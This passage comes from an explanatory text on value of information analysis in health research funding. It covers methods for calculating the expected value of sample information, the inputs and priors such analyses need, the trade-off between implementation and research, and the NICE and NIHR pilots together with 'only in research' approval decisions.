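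Anyone with the saved runs can use regression, even without access to the model. It works poorly when the trial measures more than five or six outcomes, and it gives wrong answers if the summary omits something important or the curve fits badly. SAVI, a free web tool from the University of Sheffield, makes regression fairly easy. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* describes how researchers used SAVI and 3,000 runs of an existing diabetes model to value 24 possible trials of an online programme for keeping weight off.

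Nicolas Menzies's **importance sampling** method also reuses the saved runs. The analyst first averages out the inputs that the trial won't inform, which is the main step in calculating the EVPPI. For each imaginary trial, the computer then calculates how probable the trial's data would be given the inputs in each row. It averages net benefit across the rows, giving more weight to those that make the data more probable.

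The analyst must write down the exact probability formula for the data, but the number of outcomes hardly matters. The method works poorly for large trials because any particular set of data from thousands of patients is extremely improbable under every row, so the computed probabilities approach zero and the weights become unreliable. An inaccurate EVPPI also makes the EVSI inaccurate, and the method gives no measure of its own error.

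**Gaussian approximation.** Hawre Jalal and Fernando Alarid-Escudero's method expresses the prior as an imaginary sample of N₀ patients, much as Claxton did. For a trial of N patients, the variance of the possible updated estimates is a fraction N / (N + N₀) of the prior variance. For the shoulder trial, N₀ is about 24 patients per arm, so 319 per arm gives a fraction of 93 per cent. The analyst fits a regression of net benefit on the inputs, moves each simulated input towards its average to match the reduced variance, and uses the regression to predict the new net benefits.

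Once the analyst knows N₀, trying another trial size takes almost no extra computation. In simple cases N₀ comes from the prior or from earlier studies, but in others finding it can take a lot of simulation. The method can be inaccurate when N₀ is small. Its accuracy also depends on how well the regression fits, and flexible regressions become difficult with more than five or six outcomes.

**Moment matching**, developed by Anna Heath and colleagues, keeps the nested simulation but cuts the number of imaginary trials from thousands to between 30 and 50. After each one, the computer updates the inputs, reruns the model and records how much variance in net benefit is left. The original variance minus the average remaining variance is the amount the trial is expected to explain. The analyst then rescales the results of the EVPPI calculation to have that variance, and computes the EVSI from them.

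This method works with many outcomes, and an extended version covers a range of sample sizes for a fixed amount of extra computation. But it needs the original model, a Bayesian analysis of the trial data and an accurate EVPPI. The earlier example would take about seven hours with 5,000 runs for each of 50 imaginary trials, and a model that simulates patients one by one could take much longer. The method also becomes unreliable if the original simulation was small or the proposed trial has fewer than 10 patients. It works best when the inputs the trial would inform have an EVPPI above about 40 per cent of the EVPI.

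For a trial with one or two main outcomes, regression is usually the easiest choice. The other methods are more useful when there are many outcomes or the funder wants to compare many trial sizes.

### Recent extensions

Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, make the imaginary studies more realistic by simulating trials in which some patients are more likely than others to have missing results. For instance, older patients or those in the most pain might be less likely to return a questionnaire. The method fills the gaps by multiple imputation, a standard technique that predicts each missing value several times from the available data, and then uses regression to calculate the EVSI.

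Missing data lowered the EVSI in both of Benetti and colleagues' test models. Trial designers usually compensate by recruiting more patients in proportion to the expected losses, as the planners of the shoulder trial did. But Benetti and colleagues found that restoring the original EVSI took more extra patients than standard adjustments add. They cite a review that found about 20 per cent of participants missing in an average study.

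*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) extends the calculation to studies affected by confounding, where patients who get one treatment differ in other ways from those who get another. Large observational studies are often cheaper than trials, so a funder needs to know how much confounding reduces their value.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers decision-makers who hold a set of probability distributions because they can't settle on one. The value of information then depends on the rule they use to make decisions. The paper cites the 2025 version of voi, ConVOI's free R package for value of information calculations.

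### Doing without a full model

A funder with 50 applications to review by next month doesn't have time to wait for a disease model for each one. *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research* (Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues, 2011) proposed using an existing clinical study in place of the model where possible. If the study measured everything that matters to the decision, the value of information can be calculated directly from the uncertainty in its results.

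Rothery and colleagues give three conditions for using a study's results without a full disease model. The study must capture all the important differences between the options, the important outcomes must happen while it is running, and patients must not face other causes of death or illness afterwards that would change the comparison. A trial of two treatments for a short infection might meet these conditions, but the heart drugs would not, because most of the QALYs came in the years after treatment. If a study stops at an intermediate outcome, the analyst can sometimes add a simple model with a few inputs. SWOG, an American cancer trials network, tried a version of this with small Markov models.

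Minimal modelling may oversimplify the disease. It also can't give an EVPPI for anything that isn't a separate input, so it may show that more evidence is worth having but not what kind. Because the calculation depends on one study, it is hard to adapt to a related decision.

Rapid VOI, the approach behind the shoulder calculation, requires less information than a full disease model. Glynn and colleagues built a free online tool for it called RANE (Rapid Assessment of the Need for Evidence). The user enters the primary outcome, how patients do on current care, the likely effect of the new treatment and its uncertainty, and the number of patients a year. The user also enters the minimum worthwhile difference, the cost and length of the study, the time horizon and the discount rate. Most funding applications already contain much of this information.

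RANE calculates only the EVPI, so a trial of 30 patients looks as informative as a trial of 3,000. It also values only the uncertainty in the primary outcome. Side effects and costs enter through the minimum worthwhile difference, a single number, so measuring them more precisely appears to have no value. In the shoulder example with an invented risk of re-tears, RANE would have reported an EVPI of 0.94 points per patient instead of 1.43.

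For the heart drugs, a rapid analysis of deaths would probably have identified the right trial, because the risk of death accounted for nearly all the uncertainty in the original comparison. The rapid analysis would have missed the much larger value of studying clopidogrel unless somebody had thought to include it. A full model can also leave out an important treatment, but building one gives analysts more time to notice what is missing.

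The simplest approach is narrative. A funding panel asks how many patients face the decision, how uncertain the effect is, how serious a wrong choice would be and how soon the results will arrive, without calculating anything. This costs almost nothing and can consider benefits that are hard to measure, but it gives no sense of scale. A panel would struggle to guess that an expected loss of £43 per patient justified considering research costing up to £20 million, or that one more drug would raise the limit nearly twentyfold.

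There is some evidence that experts can still find the right questions this way. Philips and colleagues calculated the value of further research after NICE had issued its guidance on the heart drugs in 2002. NICE's committee had already recommended research on patients not scheduled for the artery procedure, on the choice between these drugs and clopidogrel, and on risk factors that could guide treatment. All three recommendations match the later analysis fairly well. But this is only one case, and the researchers had built the cost-effectiveness model to inform the committee, so its members weren't relying on intuition alone.

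### Computation or model building

Computation no longer limits the method for most decisions. Jackson and colleagues say the computation gets little harder as models become more complex, provided the analyst can express all the uncertainty as distributions on the inputs and save a sample of inputs and outputs. A health economist who already has such a sample can often estimate the EVSI in an afternoon.

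Building the model takes longer. Glynn and colleagues say the time needed to construct and validate one remains a barrier, and *Rapid Value of Information Using Minimal Modelling*, by Rothery, Glynn and Koffijberg, makes the same point about analysts' time and resources. These researchers are promoting their own shortcut, and Glynn and colleagues don't report how many hours a model takes. Their claim is still plausible, because analysts have to gather evidence for every input and check that the model behaves sensibly, and faster algorithms don't shorten either task.

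Computing time can still be a problem for models that simulate individual patients or the spread of an infection, and for trials whose design changes as results come in. In the heart-drug study, though, adding one drug to the list of options changed the answer most, and faster computing would not have shown that the drug should be added.

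## The inputs and where medicine gets them

Full models and shortcuts both depend on inputs that somebody has to find or guess. Glynn and colleagues list nine as the minimum for valuing a trial, and suggest that funders should expect to see all nine before deciding.

| Input | Usual source | Shoulder trial | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Trial proposal | Shoulder index at 12 weeks | A choice, which may miss harms |
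| Baseline rate | Registries, earlier trials | Not needed | Fairly firm |
| Relative effect and its uncertainty | Pilot trials, meta-analyses, experts | 5.5 points better (from 19.8 better to 8.7 worse) | Soft |
| Patients per year | Hospital statistics, registries | 9,000 | Firm |
| Minimum worthwhile difference | Tariffs, clinical judgement | 0 | Soft |
| Study cost | Proposal budget | £1.8 million | Firm |
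| Study duration | Recruitment plans, similar trials | 4.5 years | Fairly firm, with a risk of delay |
| Time horizon | Judgement | 20 years | Very soft |
| Discount rate | Convention | 3.5% | A policy choice |

### Inputs that are mostly easy to find

The primary outcome can be binary (dead or alive), continuous (a pain score) or the time until an event, such as a cancer returning. If the primary outcome leaves out an important harm, precision in the other eight inputs won't make up for that.

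The baseline rate is how often the outcome occurs under current care. A treatment that cuts deaths by a tenth saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients if 20 per cent of them would otherwise die, but only two if 2 per cent would. Analysts take the rate from disease registries, which try to record every case, or from the control groups of earlier trials, although patients who join trials may differ from other patients. The shoulder trial didn't need a baseline rate because its effect is measured as a difference in points.

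The figure of 9,000 shoulder patients comes from NHS hospital statistics. Such counts are usually reliable, but the analyst still has to decide whom to count. *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions* (Glynn, 2019) points out that a trial's results may also help patients in other countries. Leaving those patients out is reasonable for a funder that serves the NHS, but it understates what the research is worth to the world.

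The study cost is in the application, though the budget may omit what hospitals spend on supporting the trial. Glynn also considers what else the money could have funded. He cites estimates that the NHS gains about one QALY for every £15,000 of extra spending, which is well below NICE's threshold. At that rate, the money for a £2 million study could instead have produced about 133 QALYs.

Study duration depends mainly on recruitment. RaCeR 2 finished recruiting more than five months late, so a funder might allow more time than applicants promise. Analysts can use a standard discount rate, normally 3.5 per cent in Britain and commonly 3 per cent in the United States. Using the lower rate would raise the ceiling on the shoulder trial's value by only about 6 per cent.

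The minimum worthwhile difference is harder to determine. Part of it can be calculated from costs. Suppose early rehabilitation cost an extra £500 per patient (an invented figure). At £25,000 per QALY, that money would buy 0.02 QALYs elsewhere, equivalent to about 4 points on the shoulder index. Requiring a 4-point improvement would more than double the ceiling on the trial's value, so a small error in the cost matters. Analysts can look up prices in national tariffs, but for side effects, somebody has to judge how much pain relief would make up for a given risk of another tear.

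Sometimes cost is what's most worth studying. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) estimated the value of possible studies of HIV self-testing programmes in Malawi, using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count healthy life lost to illness and early death. A study of programme costs, which could report within a year, would avert up to 67,000 DALYs. Research on health outcomes would avert up to 12,000, and only if the programmes went ahead in the meantime. An analysis based on the nine inputs couldn't have found this, because it would have taken cost as known.

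### Priors when there are no data

The trial is meant to measure the relative effect, so the existing evidence on it is often poor. The shoulder team had a pilot. For other treatments, a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies, can supply the prior. Many applicants have neither, often because the lack of evidence is their reason for proposing a trial.

*Constructing Relative Effect Priors for Research Prioritization and Trial Design* (Glynn, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to construct a prior, a probability distribution for how well a treatment works compared with an alternative. One is structured elicitation, in which an analyst asks experts which effects are plausible and how likely each is, then turns their answers into a distribution. This takes time, and the people who know a treatment best may be the ones who want the trial.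 SWOG, the American cancer trials network, had difficulty getting priors from its experts. Another way is to borrow evidence from related treatments or groups of patients.

The third approach, which the 2023 paper develops, uses the record of past trials, because a new treatment is unlikely to work far better than almost everything that researchers have tested for similar diseases. The data came from a Cochrane review of 743 publicly funded trials in Britain and the United States, with 297,744 patients. The reviewers included every trial in a series, published or not, which reduces the bias from unpublished failures.

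For trial i in disease area A, the model is:

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, seᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ_A, τ_A²)

μ_A ~ N(M, η²)

Here yᵢ is the effect reported for the trial, on a logarithmic scale, and θᵢ is the true effect. The two differ by chance, and the standard error seᵢ measures the typical size of the difference. True effects within a disease area vary around that area's average, μ_A, and the area averages vary around an overall average, M. The estimate for an area with few trials therefore draws partly on trials in other areas. The prior is the model's prediction of the true effect in the next trial.

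The table gives the predictions as odds or hazard ratios, which compare how often or how quickly a bad outcome occurs. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. The last column is calculated from the same distributions.

| Disease area | Comparisons | Central ratio | 95% range | Chance that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 725 | 0.92 | 0.57–1.47 | 64% |
| Circulatory system | 22 | 0.96 | 0.38–2.40 | 54% |
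| Nervous system | 19 | 1.11 | 0.32–3.88 | 43% |
| Mental health and behaviour | 16 | 1.13 | 0.53–2.38 | 38% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 14 | 0.82 | 0.33–2.02 | 67% |
| Health status and contact with services | 12 | 0.68 | 0.10–4.85 | 65% |
| Muscles and bones | 9 | 0.81 | 0.33–1.99 | 68% |
| Injury and poisoning | 6 | 0.56 | 0.18–1.73 | 84% |
| Digestive system | 5 | 0.97 | 0.52–1.80 | 54% |
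| Other or unknown | – | 0.86 | 0.25–3.03 | 59% |

New treatments do better on average in seven of the nine named areas, but every range includes 1. The cancer prior is the most useful because it has the most data and the narrowest range. Researchers who plan a cancer trial around a hazard ratio of 0.5 are hoping for an effect outside that range, which should contain 95 per cent of true effects.

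The other priors are much weaker. The one for injuries depends on six comparisons, plus whatever the model borrows from the other areas. None of the trials is more recent than 2009, and the analysis leaves out continuous outcomes because there were too few of them, so the shoulder team couldn't have used it. Glynn and colleagues recommend caution with these figures and suggest testing several priors and showing experts the past results before asking for their opinions.

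They tried the cancer prior on a proposed American trial of 616 people with bladder cancer. The trial would test whether priming patients with BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine also used against this cancer, improves on standard care. With standard care, the cancer returns in 25 per cent of patients a year. Nobody had studied the new treatment's effect. A "noninformative" prior, which treats every annual recurrence rate from 0 to 100 per cent as about equally likely, gave the trial an EVSI of $3.8 billion. The prior from past cancer trials put the rate at 22 per cent, with a range of 15 to 33, and the EVSI fell to $2.1 billion.

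Although it is flat, this prior implies a 75 per cent chance that the extra treatment makes recurrence more common, because three-quarters of the possible rates are above 25 per cent. It also gives some weight to the possibility that the treatment nearly eliminates recurrence, and few cancer doctors would believe either. Both EVSIs far exceed the likely cost of a 616-person trial, so the choice of prior here matters mostly for ranking the trial against others.

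### How long evidence lasts

Analysts have to estimate how long a trial's results will stay useful, because no registry records it. The analysts of the bladder trial used 10 years and called it an assumption. In *A practical application of value of information and prospective payback of research*, Andronis, Billingham and colleagues (2016) asked experts and used five years for a lung cancer trial and two for a prostate cancer trial.

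These periods also start at different times. The shoulder trial's 20 years include the 4.5 years before it reports. Andronis and colleagues start counting only when the results come out, which they put at seven years after the trial starts. Comparing two periods without checking when each one starts can therefore lead to an error of years.

Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, call the usual time horizons "seemingly arbitrary". A result loses its value when a better treatment arrives, a price changes or other research answers the question. A fixed horizon is a crude substitute for predicting these events, because it assumes that the decision stays the same for, say, 20 years and then suddenly becomes irrelevant.

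Philips and colleagues propose modelling the changes directly. In their model, the value of resolving all the uncertainty in a decision can rise or fall over time. A new competing treatment might make the choice harder, as when adding clopidogrel to the heart-drug model raised the EVPI nearly twentyfold. But the value of the particular facts that today's research could establish tends to decline. They think this could help funders decide when to do research as well as whether to do it, though they acknowledge serious technical difficulties in the modelling.

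A simpler compromise is to give the evidence a half-life. Suppose the shoulder result has a constant yearly chance of becoming obsolete, set so that the chance it is obsolete within 10 years is 50 per cent. The ceiling on the trial's value would then be about 52,000 points, compared with 87,727 for a fixed horizon of 20 years and 36,700 for a fixed horizon of 10. The half-life is still a guess, but it allows for both early obsolescence and results that last for decades.

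Glynn suggests improving the guess by checking trial registries for studies already under way and looking at applications to market new drugs. Where little is known, the analyst can work out how short the horizon would have to be to change the decision. According to Andronis and colleagues, the lung cancer trial would be worth funding if its results stayed useful for two months. The prostate cancer trial would need 20 months, which leaves four months to spare on a two-year horizon.

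### From a trial outcome to QALYs

To convert a trial's outcome into QALYs, analysts look for earlier studies that measured both the outcome and patients' quality of life. For a trial in people with head injuries, Glynn estimated the costs and QALYs of patients who recover and of those who don't. For a dementia trial, he used the relationship between scores on a cognitive test and quality of life.

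Suitable studies don't always exist. Andronis and colleagues found no usable quality-of-life figures for their lung cancer patients in research published before 2004, when the trial's investigators applied for funding. Experts supplied an average of 0.65 for patients whose cancer hadn't progressed and 0.2 less for those whose cancer had. For the prostate trial, they could use EQ-5D answers from patients in its earlier phase.

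Woods and colleagues offer a spreadsheet that needs only a few points on the curve linking the outcome to health. In their example, the probability that patients respond to treatment is 10 per cent, with a range of 4 to 19. The programme averts 1,000 DALYs at the low end, 2,000 at the central value and 3,000 at the high end. It costs $450,000, which could avert 1,500 DALYs elsewhere. The spreadsheet fits a line through the points and calculates that the programme does more harm than good if the response rate is below 7 per cent. Perfect information about the response rate would avert 59 DALYs on average, so a study of it would be worth at most $17,800. If no earlier model or study supplies the points, experts can estimate them.

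An error in this conversion changes a trial's value proportionally, unless it also changes which treatment is better. Even if the shoulder trial's figure of 0.00471 QALYs per point were five times too high, the planned trial would still be worth slightly more than its cost at £25,000 per QALY. But an error that large would be much more likely to change the trial's rank among other proposals.

### Whether practice follows the evidence

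Uptake isn't among the nine inputs because standard VOI assumes that doctors always use the treatment that looks best on current evidence, both before and after the study. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, separate the gain from better evidence from the gain from acting on the evidence already available. They compare the expected net benefit in four situations:

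| | Current information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | A | B |
| Perfect implementation | C | D |

The EVPI is D − C. The value of perfect implementation is C − A, the gain from giving everyone the treatment that is best on current evidence. Orlistat, a drug for obesity, had an expected net benefit of £163 per patient (C), with a QALY valued at £30,000. Only about half of eligible patients took it, so the average benefit was £82 (A). With perfect information and perfect implementation, it would be £187 (D). Perfect implementation was therefore worth £81 per patient, and perfect information £24.

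Fenwick and colleagues did the same calculation for two other pieces of NICE guidance, using simplified models and counting patients over eight years:

| Guidance | Patients treated as recommended | Value of perfect information | Value of perfect implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use orlistat for obesity | 50% | £2.0m | £6.8m |
| Use zanamivir for high-risk patients with flu | 0.3% | £5.6m | £6.6m |
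| Don't remove healthy wisdom teeth | 20% | About zero | £5.7m |

Another trial of removing healthy wisdom teeth would have been a waste of money, because there was hardly any doubt that removing them was a bad idea. The problem was that about 80 per cent of the relevant patients had the operation anyway.

In the shoulder example, the whole NHS initially uses slings, although early rehabilitation looks better by 5.5 points. Switching immediately would be worth 5.5 × 9,000 = 49,500 points a year, while resolving the uncertainty about which treatment is better would be worth 8,584. When the treatments look almost equally good, resolving the uncertainty is worth more than switching, because switching gains almost nothing and the EVPI is near its peak.

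A high implementation value can still be a poor reason to change practice quickly. Glynn describes the evidence available before CRASH, a large trial of corticosteroids for people with head injuries. A meta-analysis of 19 earlier trials estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.93, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 1.18, which implies a 75 per cent chance that the drugs saved lives. About 8,800 people a year had such injuries in Britain, and 12 per cent of them received steroids. Treating the rest was expected to save 147 lives a year, and resolving the uncertainty was expected to save 39. CRASH then found that steroids increase deaths, so a successful campaign to promote them would have killed people.

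Glynn warns against judging the earlier decision with hindsight, since the trial could have come out differently. But he also notes that a change in practice can be difficult and costly to reverse, so waiting for more research is sometimes better. The 147 and the 39 don't account for this.

Fenwick and colleagues also consider what happens if nobody makes a separate effort to change practice. The value of perfect information is then only B − A, which is zero if doctors ignore the results. It can even be negative, for example if a study confirms that a drug works and doctors prescribe it more even though it costs too much for its benefits.

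*Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) provides a framework for correcting VOI estimates when uptake is incomplete. If hospitals took five years to act fully on the shoulder result, with uptake rising steadily from zero, a simple correction would lower the ceiling on the trial's value by about a fifth.

### Counting the change in practice as a benefit

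Prospective payback, an older approach, values a trial mainly by how it would change practice. The analyst imagines several possible results, such as favourable, inconclusive and unfavourable, and asks experts how prescribing would change after each. The value of a result is the net benefit with the trial minus the net benefit without it, after subtracting the trial's cost. The analyst then averages these values, weighting each by the assumed probability of that result.

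Andronis and colleagues applied both methods to two real trial proposals, using only evidence available when the trial researchers applied for funding. The lung cancer trial compared two platinum drugs, cisplatin and carboplatin, each combined with another chemotherapy drug. The prostate cancer trial compared standard chemotherapy with three versions that added drugs for cancer in the bones.

| | Lung cancer trial | Prostate cancer trial |
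|---|---|---|
| Cost | £0.34m | £2.54m |
| EVPI | £13.1m | £8.6m |
| EVSI | £9.3m | £3.1m |
| Net benefit by VOI (ENBS) | £9.0m | £0.55m |
| Net benefit by payback | £1.9m–£2.4m | £1.5m–£3.3m |

Both trials were worth funding under either method, but the two methods gave different estimates of their value. VOI put the lung trial's net benefit about 16 times higher than the prostate trial's. Payback, with equal weights on the possible results, put the prostate trial slightly ahead, at £2.3 million compared with £1.9 million. A funder with a fixed budget would care more about net benefit per pound spent, and the lung trial ranked higher on that measure under both methods.

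Andronis and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how each method handles possible results and uptake. VOI assumes that everyone follows the evidence, which helps explain its higher figure for the lung trial. In the payback analysis, a favourable result raised a drug's share of prescriptions only from 50 to 75 per cent. Payback gave the higher figure for the prostate trial, probably because the best option on existing evidence, chemotherapy plus strontium-89, had only about 5 per cent of prescriptions. Payback includes the benefit of persuading doctors to use a treatment that already looks best, which VOI leaves out.

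Whether a trial pays for itself depends heavily on the assumed probability of each result, and also on the assumed uptake. An inconclusive result changes nothing and wastes the cost of the trial. If the other results are equally likely, the prostate trial stops being worthwhile when the chance of an inconclusive result exceeds about 58 per cent, and the lung trial when it exceeds about 90 per cent. The lung trial would pay for itself if the better drug's share rose by 3.8 percentage points, but the prostate trial would need a rise of 18.5 points.

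Fenwick and colleagues object that payback mixes up two different benefits. A trial is an expensive way to persuade doctors of something the evidence already supports, and guidance or financial incentives might do it for less. The objection is good when those alternatives would work. But shoulder surgeons who worry about re-tears may not change their practice based on a pilot with 73 patients. If only a large trial would convince them, the analyst can fairly count some of the 49,500 points a year as a benefit of the trial, as long as the report lists them separately from the 8,584.

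Payback was quicker than VOI, but most of the work came before either analysis. Andronis and colleagues spent about six months on the literature review and decision model for each trial. After that, payback took two weeks and VOI took six weeks, mostly to program and run the EVSI calculations.

Later events can't easily show which method was closer. Andronis (2015), in *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*, points out that a trial's benefits take years to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the meantime. A wrong prediction may also result from bad inputs rather than a bad method. Checking the inputs one at a time is more practical, since a funder can compare forecasts of recruitment and uptake with what happened in trials that have reported.

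## Use by NICE and British research funders

More than a decade before Andronis and colleagues valued two past trial proposals, health economists from York and Sheffield ran two pilots of VOI with committees that were still deciding what research to support. One was for NICE, and the other was for the NHS Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which funds studies of treatments and tests and is now part of NIHR.

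### Four topics for the HTA programme

Panels of independent experts and patients rank suggested research topics for the HTA programme. For each topic, the programme prepares them a "vignette", a summary of the clinical problem and the existing evidence. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory and value of information analysis* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) describes an attempt to give the panels VOI results as well.

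Three of the topics went to panels in September 2002 and February 2003: screening for age-related macular degeneration (which destroys central vision), manual therapy for asthma, and manual therapy for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The fourth topic, low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections, went to the programme's Prioritisation Strategy Group in March 2003.

The analysts built a model for each topic and met the programme's deadlines, although no topic satisfied all the criteria they had set for choosing cases. Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work by researchers with a mix of experience. Claxton and colleagues say this work needs 10 to 12 calendar weeks, partly because finding the evidence takes time.

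Ginnelly, Claxton and colleagues (2005), in *Using value of information analysis to inform publicly funded research priorities*, divided the children into eight groups, by sex and by whether urine flowed back from the bladder towards the kidneys. At £30,000 per QALY, long-term antibiotic treatment looked cost-effective compared with short courses for all eight groups, but it was much less clear which antibiotic to use. A study with longer follow-up looked potentially worthwhile, particularly for girls without the backflow.

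The pilot also showed that the analysts needed the committees to say early on exactly which decision the research would inform and which existing studies the model should use. They also needed a way to give weak studies less weight, and access to clinical experts while designing the model. Claxton and colleagues suggest preparing the vignette and the VOI analysis together, and doing so for only some topics. At six weeks each, one full-time researcher could analyse about eight topics a year.

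### Six NICE appraisals

The NICE pilot was faster because most of the models already existed. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005) covered six topics from recent NICE appraisals, including the heart drugs. The teams that had written the original assessments did the reanalysis. The main calculations were finished within four weeks, and NICE had the results about five weeks after approving the work.

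The table gives the EVPI for the population of England and Wales.

| Topic | Population EVPI | Evidence worth most |
|---|---|---|
| Clopidogrel and dipyridamole to prevent strokes and heart attacks | £865m after a stroke, £710m after a heart attack, £240m–£250m in two other groups | Effect on deaths |
| Heart drugs (glycoprotein IIb/IIIa antagonists) | £171m | Effect on deaths |
| Drugs for multiple sclerosis | £86.2m | Effect on progression of the disease |
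| Antiviral drugs for flu in healthy adults | £66.7m | Quality of life during flu |
| Liquid-based cytology for cervical screening | £2.8m or £20m, depending on the scenario | How often the test raises a false alarm |
| Screening for macular degeneration | £6.2m or £15.3m, depending on the patient's eyesight | Quality of life with and without treatment |

Several of these results favoured different research from what people might have expected. Learning how bad it is to have flu was worth £44.3 million. Perfect information about whether the drugs relieve flu symptoms, the obvious subject for another trial, was worth only £430,000 for oseltamivir, £230,000 for amantadine and nothing for zanamivir. For macular degeneration, finding out how much treatment improves patients' lives was more valuable than studying screening, which was the original recommendation.

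Evidence about the cost of care and quality of life may be cheaper to collect than evidence about a drug's effects. In multiple sclerosis, information about the effects of two of the drugs was worth £14 million and £13.6 million, but collecting it would need a randomised trial. Information about the cost of care was worth £10 million and information about quality of life £6 million, and researchers could collect both without an experiment.

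The estimates were much less stable than the treatment recommendations. People being screened for macular degeneration check their own sight at home, and nobody knew how much this would change their chance of seeing a specialist. Three assumptions about this effect gave EVPIs from £6.3 million to £30.5 million for one group of patients, though the best policy was the same under all three. For the heart drugs, the pilot's figure, which includes clopidogrel as an option, was £171 million, but Philips and colleagues later published £389 million for a similar comparison. A committee could rely on the difference between £865 million and £2.8 million, but not on the ranking of the topics in between.

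Four weeks is also close to a best case, because Claxton and colleagues chose appraisals that already nearly met NICE's new standards. They say many other assessment teams were "ill-equipped" to do even the probabilistic analysis that VOI builds on.

### What the committees did with the results

Claxton, Eggington and colleagues reported in a 2004 conference abstract on the NICE pilot that the results "were used to inform the recommendations" of NICE's Research and Development Committee. According to some later accounts, committees found the analyses interesting but made the same decisions they would have made without them. Both could be true, since a committee can consider an analysis without changing its mind.

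The pilots showed that analysts could deliver VOI on time, but there is no good evidence that it changed a decision. The HTA panels received short reports on each case, and their members filled in questionnaires about them. The conclusions of both pilot reports address feasibility and name no topic that a committee funded, dropped or redesigned because of the VOI results. The full NICE report, published eight months after the abstract, still presents the committee's use of VOI as undecided and gives options for NICE to consider.

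NICE's committee was also badly placed to act on the results. It could only promote questions to funders such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, which controlled by far the largest sums for health research. Claxton and colleagues expected these two to be unfamiliar with VOI or even to reject it, because they relied on conventional statistics. The committee also had to compare recommendations from all of NICE's programmes, but only the appraisal programme could produce VOI estimates. Even there, the cost-effectiveness threshold varied between appraisals, so the estimates weren't strictly comparable.

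A more basic problem is what the statistician Anthony O'Hagan called the "data gap". A model may need an estimate of how well a drug works in ordinary use, but the analyst has only its effect in a trial, where patients take their medicine more reliably. Most models assume the two effects are equal, which understates the uncertainty in the decision. It also overstates the value of another trial of the same kind, because that trial would measure the trial effect more precisely without showing how it differs from the effect in ordinary use. Claxton and colleagues suggest that research on this difference may sometimes be worth more than another trial.

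They still thought VOI was better than the usual approach, in which a funding committee considers how important a question is, whether a study is feasible and how good its methods are, and then votes. Claxton and colleagues call this an informal value of information analysis that each member does in their head, with no stated measure of what the research is for. They add that a vote picks out the most common opinion, whereas expected value depends on the average. If nine members think a study is worthless and one correctly sees a chance of an enormous benefit, the committee will vote against it.

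That is a fair criticism of voting, but it isn't evidence that formal estimates lead to better choices. Testing that would require comparing committees that had the estimates with committees that didn't, and neither pilot was designed to do this.

Claxton and Sculpher (2006) draw on both pilots in *Using Value of Information Analysis to Prioritise Health Research*. They point out that decisions to adopt treatments increasingly rest on explicit analysis, while decisions about research don't. They also argue that, besides ranking topics, VOI can help decide which patients a study should include, which treatments it should compare, what it should measure and how long it should last.

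### When approval rules out a trial

The reasoning behind VOI has played a clearer role in decisions about new treatments with limited evidence. Besides approving or rejecting a treatment, NICE can choose "only in research" or "approval with research". Claxton, Palmer and colleagues worked out when each of these two options is appropriate in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* (2012), using a review of NICE guidance up to January 2010 and four case studies. Some of these researchers sat on NICE's appraisal committees at the time.

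The simple rule is to choose "approval with research" if the treatment looks cost-effective and "only in research" if it doesn't. Claxton and colleagues argue that this rule is incomplete because approval can make the research impossible. The table shows the choices for a treatment with no large irrecoverable costs to the health service.

| | Research is worthwhile and possible after approval | Research is worthwhile but impossible after approval | Research isn't worthwhile |
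|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment looks cost-effective | Approval with research | Only in research or plain approval, whichever is expected to produce more health | Approval |
| Treatment doesn't look cost-effective | Only in research | Only in research | Rejection |

A randomised trial needs patients who will let chance decide their treatment. Once any doctor can prescribe the new drug, patients who want it have no reason to risk being given the old one. Doctors may also feel it's wrong to withhold a drug that NICE has approved. The manufacturer, which might have paid for a trial to get the drug approved, could now lose sales if the results are bad.

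The invented drug from earlier has an even chance of a net benefit of −0.14 or 0.26 QALYs per patient, or 0.06 on average. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year need treatment, the decision will matter for 10 years, and a trial takes three. If the service approves the drug without running the trial, it can expect to gain 600 QALYs compared with keeping the old drug. If it allows the drug only in research, nearly everyone gets the old drug for three years, and then the remaining 7,000 patients get whichever drug the trial favours.

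| Policy | QALYs gained if the trial is always right | QALYs gained if the trial is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, no trial | 600 | 600 |
| Only in research | 910 | 630 |
| Approval with research | 1,090 | 810 |

With a perfect trial, only in research is much better than plain approval, even though it denies most patients a drug that is expected to help them. With the less accurate trial, the advantage is only 30 QALYs, and a trial costing £2 million would use money that could buy 80 QALYs at £25,000 each. Approval is then slightly better. Time matters too. If even a perfect trial took six years, only in research would gain 520 QALYs, less than plain approval. Approval with research is best in every version, but only if patients will still join the trial. (These figures leave out discounting and the few patients who get the new drug in the trial.)

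Glynn found a similar conflict in one of the NIHR proposals he analysed, on how soon to give people with head injuries drugs that prevent blood clots. Early treatment was expected to produce 79 extra recoveries a year, after allowing for its costs, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 33 fewer recoveries per 100 patients to 31 more. Glynn estimated that if approval would rule out the trial, allowing early treatment only in research would produce more recoveries than approving it, even though the trial would take five years. The funder would still have to decide whether the extra recoveries were worth the trial's £2.9 million cost.

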